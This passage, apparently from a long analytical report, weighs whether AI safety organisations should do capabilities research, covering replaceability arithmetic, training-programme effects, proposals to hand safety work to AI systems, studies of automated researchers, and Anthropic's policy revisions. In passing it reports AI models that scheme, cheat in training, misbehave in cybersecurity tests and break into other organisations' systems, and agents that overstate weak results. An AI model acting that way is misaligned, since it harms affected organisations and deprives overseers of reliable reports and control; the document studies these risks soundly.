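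Many safety organisations have some influence without their own frontier model. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research didn't need one to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. A supporter of the influence argument could reply that outsiders depend on developers for access. But building a capable model wouldn't give an organisation the right to inspect anyone else's, so this is a better argument for laws that guarantee access than for capabilities research.

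### Replaceability

The remaining argument tries to show that the harm is small:

1. If a safety organisation doesn't make a particular advance, somebody else soon will.
2. The organisation therefore brings the advance forward only slightly.
3. The benefits of doing the work are greater than the harm from this slight acceleration.

If one organisation has little effect on the pace of progress, it could do capabilities research even if it believed that faster progress was dangerous. One of 80,000 Hours' respondents estimated the size of the effect from the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, one more would speed up each year's progress by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half, and a team of thirty would speed it up by just under two days.

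These averages may be misleading. Many researchers at the conference were not working on general AI capabilities, and another respondent thought a few very talented people account for a large share of progress. A safety organisation that hires such people could speed up progress out of proportion to its size.

The premise that somebody else would soon do the work also becomes weaker when many organisations rely on it. Imagine 20 organisations searching independently for the same method, each of which would need 10 years on average to find it alone. If their chances of success stay constant over time, the average wait for the first discovery is

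average wait = 10 years / number of organisations searching

If all 20 organisations search, the wait for the method is 6 months. If one drops out, the wait grows by only about 10 days, so each organisation can truthfully say that its own choice hardly matters. But if 15 drop out, the wait grows to 2 years. Together they delay the method by 18 months, far more than the sum of their separate effects, which is about 150 days.

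The respondent who made the NeurIPS estimate accepted a limit of this kind, saying the argument does not apply to large developers or funders. A funder whose policy affects 15 organisations should consider what happens if all 15 change course. The original argument is stronger if those organisations do not intend to act together and well-funded companies are already searching. In the example, five safety organisations can delay the method by only two months if the other 15 searchers are companies that will keep searching regardless.

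Replaceability also reduces the safety benefit of the same work, as it did for the method against cheating on coding tasks. It does not reduce the skills staff gain in the same way, so the replaceability argument combines well with the skill argument, but it weakens the arguments from relevance and adoption. If developers will soon build the models that safety researchers need, the researchers can wait for them. If developers will soon find a safety method that improves their products, a safety organisation achieves little by finding it first.

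Kidd's view of RLHF shows how hard this is to judge even in hindsight. He thinks someone else would soon have developed it, but he also credits it with opening up promising approaches to alignment. He is evenly split on whether the work advanced capabilities unnecessarily.

### How many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets

Programmes that train safety researchers have to weigh similar effects, because some of their graduates take capabilities jobs. Commenters discussed this in March 2026 under *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programmes.

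One commenter used invented numbers to show how a programme could add capabilities researchers and still improve the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This is a very lenient test, though, because the ratio would still improve, to 9:1, if the programme sent 800 people into capabilities and only 200 into safety.

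Another commenter, who refers to MATS graduates as "our alumni", reported that about eight work in safety for every one in capabilities. He guessed that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 typical new capabilities researchers, though he thought 10 was also reasonable. In 2023, MATS had estimated that one more typical scholar in safety made up for 5 to 10 more capabilities researchers. Its reasons were that most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly mattered, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve.

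Let *v* be the number of capabilities researchers that one safety researcher offsets. For every nine alumni, eight in safety and one in capabilities, the net effect is

net effect = 8*v* − 1

| Capabilities researchers offset by one safety researcher (*v*) | Net effect of nine alumni |
|---|---|
| 100 (the commenter's estimate) | +799 |
| 10 (the figure he also finds reasonable) | +79 |
| 1 | +7 |
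| 1/8 | 0 |
| 1/10 | −0.2 |
| 1/100 (the commenter's ratio read backwards) | −0.92 |

The programme does net good if one safety researcher offsets more than an eighth of a capabilities researcher. Anyone who read 1:100 as a requirement for 100 safety researchers per capabilities researcher would wrongly conclude that the programme does harm.

The result also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. In an earlier survey, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, alumni categorised their own work. According to figures quoted in the discussion, 49% were in alignment or control jobs and 1.4% in capabilities, a ratio of 35:1. Another commenter objected that some alignment work should count as capabilities research, because it makes current models more useful without helping to control much stronger ones. If half of the eight safety jobs are like this, the net effect becomes 4*v* − 5, which is still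 strongly positive if *v* is 10 but slightly negative if *v* is 1.

Atypical researchers also matter. A commenter suggested that efforts to bring people into AI safety contributed, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that counting these companies would probably make the overall effect strongly negative. The post's author replied that anyone who counts them should also credit those efforts with the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes. That seems fair, but the total then depends on a few unusual cases that an estimate for typical graduates can't capture.

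Unlike a training programme, a safety organisation usually has to take people off safety work to start a capabilities project. Moving one typical researcher loses a safety benefit of *v* and adds a harm of 1 from acceleration. To break even, the project must produce a safety benefit of *v* + 1, which is 1 + 1/*v* times what the researcher would otherwise have achieved. If *v* is 100, the project has to do only 1% more for safety than the work it replaces, so acceleration hardly affects the decision. If *v* is 1/100, it has to do 101 times as much.

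## Advancing only the capabilities that safety research needs

A capabilities project is easier to justify if it mainly improves skills that safety research needs and developers neglect. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out the most developed proposal of this kind in their 2026 post for Redwood Research. They want AI systems to get better at reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how a future model might deceive its testers or which danger a developer should deal with first. AI with this skill might take over safety research before more dangerous systems exist.

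### Why people might hand safety work over

Handing over safety work means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of making their successors safe, without people checking most of it. Greenblatt and Stastny also include managing outside threats and making most strategic decisions. Such a handover goes further than automated safety research, which people may still supervise. Carlsmith points out that even if AI systems did research as well as top human experts, people could review the work as it came out and step in only when they found a problem.

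Greenblatt and Stastny expect such review to become too slow. Suppose a fairly responsible developer is six months ahead of a reckless rival, and its AI systems work 30 times faster than people. In those six months, each copy could do 15 years of human work. The developer would have to slow its systems down and risk losing its lead, or stop checking most of what they do. Greenblatt and Stastny also think that people will eventually be unable to control very capable systems that want to subvert them, no matter how much of the systems' work people check.

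They think a rushed handover would be hugely risky, and they would much prefer to gain more time. But if a developer can't get more time, they think its best option is probably to hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

They hope that even imperfect first systems, if honest and sensible enough, would work on their own faults and build more trustworthy successors. Greenblatt guesses that, after a good start, these systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. He gives no calculation for this, and he is not sure that faults would shrink from one generation to the next.

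### What the AI systems would need

Developers already have strong reasons to make AI systems good at ordinary AI research. Greenblatt and Stastny worry more about how well these systems will foresee safety problems, make strategic decisions with little feedback, and think clearly about philosophically confusing questions. They would aim for systems that do these things as well as the best human safety experts.

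Those experts disagree about a great deal, so it isn't obvious whose judgement the systems should match. Greenblatt names four well-known people in the field who disagree widely, and thinks judgement as good as any one of theirs would be good enough, although mistakes might make the work perhaps five times slower. He adds that human researchers would have the same disagreements. This fairly answers anyone who wants people to do the work instead, but it won't reassure anyone who thinks nobody should build such systems yet.

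The systems would also have to be trustworthy. They must not scheme, they must let people correct them or shut them down, and they must try hard even when nobody could spot a careless answer. They would have to behave this way while up to hundreds of thousands of copies worked together for months. Testing one copy may not be enough, because Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

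For most of their argument, Greenblatt and Stastny assume that other research has dealt with scheming. This is a big assumption, since they consider scheming a large part of the difficulty. Even without scheming, the systems would be hard to test, because experts might need years to check a project that would have taken people years to do. Their suggestions include testing whether a system can reproduce or improve on an institute's unpublished research, and running a long trial. At 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work.

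Developers could teach models the missing skills by training them on forecasting, or on games in which players have to act while very unsure how things work. These tasks require judgement but can still be scored. Developers could also collect examples and feedback from experts, and find out which kinds of training carry over to safety research.

Companies may do some of this anyway, because customers want help with work that is hard to check. But Greenblatt and Stastny think a company could do very well on tasks that are easy to check, then hope that the skill transfers to work that is hard to check. In most circumstances, they advise against trying to make models more useful in general, because success would clearly speed up AI progress.

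### Why the skills should arrive in weaker models

Suppose a model needs a score of 70 in conceptual reasoning before anyone should hand work over to it, and ordinary models reach that score only at a general capability of 100. If extra training lets a model with a general capability of 80 reach the same score, the developer doesn't have to build the stronger model first, which leaves more time for testing. The weaker model is also probably less likely to scheme, worse at hiding it, and easier to oversee.

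All of this depends on the developer stopping at a capability of 80. If it keeps building larger models until a fixed date, the extra training just gives it a model at 100 that reasons better, and perhaps schemes better too. If it never hands work over to the model, people will remain the bottleneck and better reasoning will help much less.

Greenblatt and Stastny themselves worry that developers may use safety as an excuse for building ever more capable models, or ignore an AI system that advises them to slow down. Developers may not even want a system with good judgement, since it might tell staff that their employer has been reckless.

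A developer might also prefer a stronger system because it would finish the safety work sooner. Greenblatt and Stastny reply that people will need a few months to prepare the handover anyway, so the extra speed matters little. Suppose the preparation takes three months and the safety work would take people 20 months. A system 20 times faster than people would finish the work in one month, and one 500 times faster in about a day, so the total falls only from four months to about three. But if the work would take people 20 years, the slower system would need a year and the faster one about two weeks. Whether the reply holds therefore depends on how much work there is, which nobody knows. The weaker systems could decide to build faster successors, but then everyone would be relying on their judgement about one of the most dangerous steps.

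There may also be no suitable weak model. If safety research requires learning from scarce evidence as efficiently as the best human experts do, a system with that ability might quickly surpass people by learning from far more data. Greenblatt guesses that safety research doesn't need it, but he isn't confident.

### Strategy and mathematics

In *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* (2026), Wei Dai suggests improving a different skill, strategic judgement. AI systems with good strategic judgement might realise that letting AI build ever more capable AI is too dangerous, and help people arrange a worldwide pause. Dai had previously wanted to make AI better at philosophy, but thinks strategy may be easier to teach because it is clearer what counts as good strategy, and models can build up to it from simpler planning tasks.

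Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the systems are misaligned, because better strategy would help them take over. Commenters added that plenty of people already understand the danger but can't get the world to coordinate, and that developers might train their models to play down the risks. One commenter expects strategic skill to improve along with general capability, but expects that advice rival groups can all trust will take deliberate work. That seems right, because a government that suspects an AI adviser of serving its developer has little reason to follow even good advice.

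A LessWrong post from May 2026 makes a similar case for mathematics. Its author expected AI to be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, well before it could automate AI research. For a while, people's ability to prove things about AI systems might therefore improve faster than their ability to build them. The author argued that theory should help safety more than capabilities, because developers can improve capabilities by trial and error, whereas a safety method may have to work every time. The author thought almost nobody was building the tools to turn large amounts of computing power into mathematics useful for safety.

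This variant requires less trust in the AI system, because a computer can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it. But somebody still has to state the right theorem. In the discussion, one researcher said there were basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI. The author replied that people could test definitions much faster if proofs were easy to produce. Another commenter thought that a full theory of how networks learn might also show developers how to train them better, so even this skill might advance capabilities as well as safety.

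### How well AI systems do research now

AI systems already do some safety research well. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 on ten problems, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents read earlier research, invented training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. They worked for up to 48 hours, and each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

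Each problem had three to five safety benchmarks. For each one, the team calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then combined the shares using a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the shares' product. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that made no progress on even one benchmark would score zero. The team also rejected methods that clearly reduced general capability.

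For all ten problems, the top-ranked method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly kept working in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the agents did more than overfit to their own tests.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

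Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct contest. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing results, while the agents could keep trying. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it. On three of the seven problems, the agents had very little to beat, because no human idea both kept the model's general capability and scored above zero.

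Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 that one researcher would earn in eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The $960 excludes the graphics processors and the work of building reliable benchmarks. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Two other studies of agents, both from Anthropic's research programmes, had similar results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some jailbreaks with very little human help. But in all these studies the agents had a score that showed whether they were improving. Chen and colleagues chose their problems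 partly for that reason.

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model credits, graphics processors and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' results as if for a major conference. They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

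The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the original authors'. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both spent less than half their credits and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and never received a recommendation to accept, but they responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the research.

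Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, and found nearly all the same faults. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some. Still, the faults go well beyond taste. For example, both papers broke the conference's basic rules because the agents ignored instructions about length.

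### Which research will speed up first

These results fit the forecast that AI will speed up most capabilities research before safety research. The forecast is based on ratings of five areas of each kind on seven factors, combining personal judgement with ratings from AI models. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 out of 10 for how easily AI could speed it up, and safety research averaged 5.21. Efficient training and the software that turns models into agents scored highest. Alignment theory scored lowest, since it depends on insight and people find it hard to tell whether they are making progress. Capabilities research also had more data and funding.

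The forecast depends heavily on one factor, how clearly researchers can see whether something worked. Without that factor, the average ratings are about 6.0 for capabilities and 5.9 for safety, so the difference nearly disappears. If the ratings are roughly right, a safety organisation could do a lot for automated safety research by building better tests of safety problems, without making any model reason better.

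In a related proposal, Carlsmith recommends automating experimental safety research first, because people already know fairly well how to judge it. The automated researchers could then help people find better ways to judge conceptual work and detect scheming. This order uses the strength that Chen and colleagues found, without requiring the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found agents lacked.

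A commenter on the forecast thought that capabilities research might lose some of its advantage over safety research. Once AI systems can reliably do week-long tasks, developers will have to wait weeks to see whether a change has helped, or find a quicker test that predicts the result. Many safety experiments can still use tasks that take minutes. However, developers have plenty of money to spend on finding quicker tests.

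### The case against selective acceleration

The LessWrong critic who thinks trust is scarcer than skill also doubts that anyone can improve these skills for safety research alone, because the same weaknesses hold back AI research in general. Kirgis and colleagues tested research on AI generally, so their results support this doubt. Any developer would want an agent that can identify when a result is too weak and when to start again.

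The critic also expects narrow gains to spread. For example, training models on logic puzzles has improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests. Adding "let's think step by step" to prompts got models to write out their reasoning before answering. This was elicitation, which draws out abilities that models already have. It worked on many kinds of problem and helped to inspire the training methods behind today's reasoning models. Someone who had used it only to get better philosophical arguments would still have found something that developers wanted.

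This example is easy to pick in hindsight, and most prompting tricks probably led nowhere. Other people might also have found this one soon anyway. But a team that wants better conceptual reasoning is looking for a method that works across many difficult questions, and that kind of method is the most likely to spread.

If developers have already found all the easy improvements, a small safety team probably won't find much either. The critic can therefore fairly object when people use this argument to call the risk of speeding up AI negligible. Someone who expects the project to succeed easily and accepts that the skills overlap can't reasonably claim that it couldn't speed up AI.

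Recent evidence suggests that trust is the scarcer of the two. After its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. It also said that as models advance, it gets harder to monitor them and to stop them from cheating in training. That is a good reason to work on trust first, but it also supports Greenblatt and Stastny's preference for weaker models.

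Greenblatt and Stastny think the balance of risks depends on the developer. On the default path, they see slightly more risk in handing over to systems that lack wisdom, competence or sufficient alignment than in handing over to schemers. For a careful developer with months to spare, they think most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. Better reasoning might therefore most help careless developers, who are also the least likely to stop at a weaker model.

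### When the gain is worth the lost time

Even a successful project leaves less time for campaigners and others whose work AI can't speed up much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the project automated safety research would arrive in 36 months and dangerous capability in 38. The project brings automated safety research forward by six months, to 30, and dangerous capability forward by two, to 36. The gap between them grows from two months to six, but all other safety work loses two months. Across the roughly 1,100 people in the September 2025 headcount, that loss is about 183 person-years.

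Let *m* be the value of one extra month in the interval, measured in months of other safety work. It should be high if automated researchers would achieve a lot, and low if they probably won't be trustworthy or nobody will use them for safety. If *s* is the number of months by which automated safety research comes forward and *d* the number for dangerous capability, then

net effect = *m* × (*s* − *d*) − *d*

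| Case | *s* | *d* | *m* | Net effect, in months of other safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| More of the gain spreads | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Most of the gain spreads | 6 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| The interval is worth half as much | 6 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The interval is worth a quarter as much | 6 | 2 | 1/4 | −1 |
| Most of the gain spreads, but the interval is worth ten times as much | 6 | 4 | 10 | +16 |

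The project does net good if *s*/*d* is greater than 1 + 1/*m*. It has to bring automated safety research forward by more than twice as much as dangerous capability when *m* is 1, and by more than five times as much when *m* is 1/4. A small team would probably move both dates by days, not months, but the same threshold applies.

The formula assumes that automated safety research arrives first. If it would otherwise arrive in 42 months, four months after dangerous capability, the same project would make both arrive in 36 months. The gap would still improve by four months, but nobody would have time to use automated safety research before dangerous capability arrived, and everyone else would lose two months. *m* can also be negative if people are likely to hand work over to scheming systems. The project would then do harm even if none of the gain spread.

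Nobody can estimate *m* well yet, but a team can get some evidence about *d* before committing itself. It could train a small model on conceptual questions and measure how much the model improves at ordinary AI research. The critic would reconsider if someone showed that a method could improve a narrow skill without also working for other skills. Until then, safety organisations have better uses for most of their staff, such as building the tests that automated safety research lacks and finding out when AI systems deserve trust.

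## What capabilities work does to an organisation's judgement and independence

A capabilities project can help safety more than it speeds up AI and still leave the organisation worse off. It may change the organisation's staff, its funders and what its leaders find easy to believe, which affects how they judge the next project. This concern applies even to a team with good evidence that its first project is worthwhile.

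### How the change happens

The objection describes a process with four steps:

1. Capability results bring an organisation money, recruits and status.
2. People who doubt the work leave or never apply, and people who like it take their places.
3. Those who remain can easily find reasons for the next project, because nobody can check its long-term effects.
4. When an earlier limit gets in the way, the organisation revises it.

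Capabilities work can change an organisation's judgement without anyone lying or changing their mind. Suppose 10 of a nonprofit's 30 staff have doubts about its first capabilities project. If five of the doubters leave and the nonprofit replaces them with five people who admire the project, the share of staff with doubts falls from a third to a sixth.

Ngo's main concern in *What just happened?* is how easily people justify what they already want to do. The future could go in many ways, and so could the past if a project had never happened. Someone who wants to do a project can concentrate on the scenarios in which it helps. To see how much this matters, imagine a project that would do harm, and suppose that each argument in its favour has a 20% chance of convincing the team anyway. If the arguments are independent,

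chance that at least one convinces the team = 1 − 0.8^(number of arguments)

If a team has an independent 20% chance of being wrongly convinced by each argument for a bad project, its chance of being convinced by at least one is 67% with five arguments and 89% with ten. Relevance, skill, adoption, influence and replaceability already provide five arguments. A team that stops looking once it finds a convincing argument will therefore often approve a bad project, even if it judges each argument fairly well.

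Ngo includes himself in this criticism. He says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also once downvoted another researcher's post about AI companies, probably because he was afraid that safety researchers would alienate OpenAI. He now compares arguments for speeding up AI a little to improve safety with an investor's promise to ride a market bubble and sell just before it bursts. Both depend on predicting other people when their decisions and one's own affect each other.

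The workplace may add to the pressure. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen points out that managers can tell safety researchers to do work they never signed up for. Ellen also thinks that spending long hours with people paid by the same company makes it harder to think clearly about safety. A commenter replied that staff who keep warning their colleagues can also change what people at a company believe, and that colleagues may find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a safety researcher, whose job is to raise such concerns.

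Both effects are plausible, and the balance probably depends on how many worried people there are and whether they have any say in hiring. Ngo thinks that he learned to deal with this kind of pressure at OpenAI, but that most of the company's alignment researchers got worse at it.

### Why restraint earns little credit

An organisation could avoid these effects by not doing capabilities research, but that choice may have drawbacks. In a comment under Ngo's post, a researcher called Jan described a retreat held in early 2023 by the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague. The group discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think in, building software around them, and fixing their weaknesses as agents. These looked like easy ways to make models more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to its theoretical work.

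Jan thinks that if ACS had pursued these ideas, it would probably have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote. ACS has been growing again since its funding increased in 2026, but Jan doesn't think this changes the argument.

This is one group's account of itself, and its difficulties may have other causes. Other people found similar ideas, so ACS may have delayed them very little by holding its own back. That uncertainty is part of the problem, because a funder can't easily tell whether a group held back something important or had nothing to hold back.

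Jan also gave the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for integrity because he left OpenAI and then warned the public about AI. If he had seen the problem earlier and never joined, hardly anyone would have noticed. People who want influence therefore have a reason to join such a company first, even if they admire those who leave.

Another commenter replied that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but would rather not die. Jan agreed that some people can keep that in mind. In his experience, however, most people's beliefs shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful, so they don't knowingly trade safety for money. He thought intelligent people just produce better justifications.

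Ngo accepts that people who show restraint can lose money and status. He thinks a community that rewards restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if it stays small. Rewards would help only if the community could check who deserves them. One suggestion in the discussion was to publish a hash of each withheld idea, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets its author prove later that it existed. Someone who had considered this objected that it takes too much effort to work out an idea well enough to prove its value. Another suggestion was to assign blame for harmful work, much as a government taxes pollution. But Christiano and Habryka couldn't agree on how much RLHF had accelerated AI, so nobody is likely to assign that blame accurately.

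### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of whether a company keeps to its own limits. The first version, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic later called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause.

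Anthropic (2026) said its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

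Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has to match them. Anthropic would rarely have such evidence about secretive competitors, so these promises may never apply.

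Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, first reacted negatively to the revision and then warmed to it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they agree that a company acting alone faces a real problem, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also report Anthropic's concern that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a model dangerous, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

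Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding. One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him to hold the company to the policy because it was an explicit commitment, unlike any vague assurances about not advancing the frontier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

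Anthropic raised a threshold for automating AI research at an awkward time. Under the old threshold, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that crossing it was getting harder to rule out and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 replaced this with a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and no longer required the explanation.

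Similarly, in May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that dangerous users were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy.

Both changes came when a limit was about to matter, as the objection predicts. But an organisation with sound judgement might also rewrite a rule when it first has to apply it, because that is when the faults show. Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It also made changes that restrict its own freedom. By July 2026 it had revised the policy four more times, and one revision gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

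Anthropic's record gives other safety organisations a good reason not to rely on limits that they write, interpret and can revise themselves, though it doesn't prove that commercial success distorted Anthropic's judgement.

### FrontierMath and Mechanize

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, lost some of its independence through a contract. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI then used the benchmark to demonstrate its o3 model, which scored just over 25%. An Epoch AI contractor complained publicly that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement (Fortune, 2025). Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented the institute from disclosing it earlier.

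Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that good benchmarks are expensive and that Epoch AI had approached several possible funders. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI can test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

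Epoch AI acknowledges that, even under the contract, it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and should have done so more systematically. Its description of the safeguards also changed. Besiroglu mentioned a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch AI says in its fuller account that it was still finalising this set of 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions without the answers.

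OpenAI only verbally promised not to train on the FrontierMath problems. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* thought a written promise would be a little more reassuring, because breaking it would carry a greater legal risk. The damage was that OpenAI could control what an independent evaluator said about a test of OpenAI's own model, though none of this shows that OpenAI cheated.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information. It also accepted a further commission from OpenAI for even harder problems. Disclosure lets outsiders take a conflict of interest into account, but an institute that expects more work from a customer still has a reason to avoid upsetting that customer.

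In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated work environments in which developers can train and test AI agents. The founders want to automate the whole economy, which they expect to create enormous wealth. They defend this aim openly and do not present it as safety research.

Mechanize is weak evidence that measuring AI distorted anyone's judgement, because the founders may have disagreed with safety researchers about the risks all along. It is better evidence that the skills transfer. People who know how to build a hard test for an AI system also know much of what they need to build a training environment, and developers will pay well for one. Even if a safety organisation decides not to sell such environments, its staff can leave to do so. It should count this risk against developing the expertise.

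### Decisions against a company's own interest

Capabilities work does not always overcome good intentions, since some companies with a lot to lose have held back. On the day Anthropic revised its policy, the US Defense Secretary told Amodei to relax the company's usage restrictions by the end of the week, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic did not allow customers to use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities. Ngo, who is otherwise very critical of the company, counts its stand against the Trump administration among the few clear cases of people in the field standing up to power.

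A case closer to the capabilities question came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI made a similar decision earlier in the year when it delayed Astra.

Anthropic's pause counts against the strongest version of the objection, because a company that sells access to its models gives up revenue when it holds back new ones. The pause also partly supports Karnofsky's side of the argument about the policy, because Anthropic paused after dropping its general promise to do so. It had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

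But a pause in general release doesn't stop a company from training models or using them in its own research, so its capabilities can keep improving. The company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. And both companies acted in a year when their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so releasing another model too early might have harmed them more than waiting. These decisions show that a commercial developer can hold back when the danger is visible, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so when neither customers nor journalists have noticed the danger.

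### Nonprofits have pressures of their own

A defender of capabilities work can reply that nonprofits have no special protection from bad incentives. A research group that depends on one philanthropic funder has a reason to favour that funder's theories. Its staff want to keep their friends and find jobs at neighbouring organisations. Ngo himself thinks that fear of losing money, power and a shared ideology often keeps people in the wider alignment community from considering alternatives.

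Ngo also warns against treating charitable giving or other altruistic sacrifices as a reason to trust someone. Altruism and integrity are different, and he thinks that criticising powerful people when few others will is much better evidence of integrity. Jan worries about people who let the fear of catastrophe overrule all their other motives, which he thinks is an unhealthy way to live and a poor way to do conceptual research.

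Nonprofits may also take longer to discover their mistakes. One commenter under Ngo's post thought it reasonable to argue that worse feedback makes nonprofits less efficient than companies. If a company sells a monitor that misses obvious misbehaviour, customers complain or leave, whereas a nonprofit can publish a paper on the same monitor, win praise from people who share its assumptions and never learn that the monitor fails in practice.

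This is a good argument for making nonprofits test their ideas in realistic conditions, but a much weaker one for capabilities research, because customers mostly report whether a product is useful. They can't tell a company that it has brought dangerous AI a month closer, or that its model would deceive them in a situation they haven't encountered. A safety organisation that starts selling capabilities gets better feedback on usefulness, but its hardest safety questions remain as hard to check. It also keeps its old funders and peers, so the new pressures add to theirs.

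### Safeguards

If an organisation still decides to do some capabilities research, the easiest protection is to invite criticism before the work starts. The LessWrong critic of selective acceleration recommends extensive criticism, in public unless the idea is dangerous. If an outside critic caught three-quarters of the bad arguments that would have convinced the team in the earlier calculation, each argument's chance of success would fall from 20% to 5%, and the chance that at least one of five succeeds would fall from 67% to 23%. The benefit disappears if the team picks a critic who shares its assumptions.

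Anthropic uses outside criticism at a later stage. Every three to six months, it publishes Risk Reports on its released models and on internal models that pose significant extra risks. Under version 3.0, outside experts must review some of these reports, and they can publish their views freely except for confidential details. Williams and Freund object that this review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic mostly assesses its own work. The trust's new powers may help, but a review of a finished model comes too late to stop the project that produced it.

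#### Keeping doubters and separating teams

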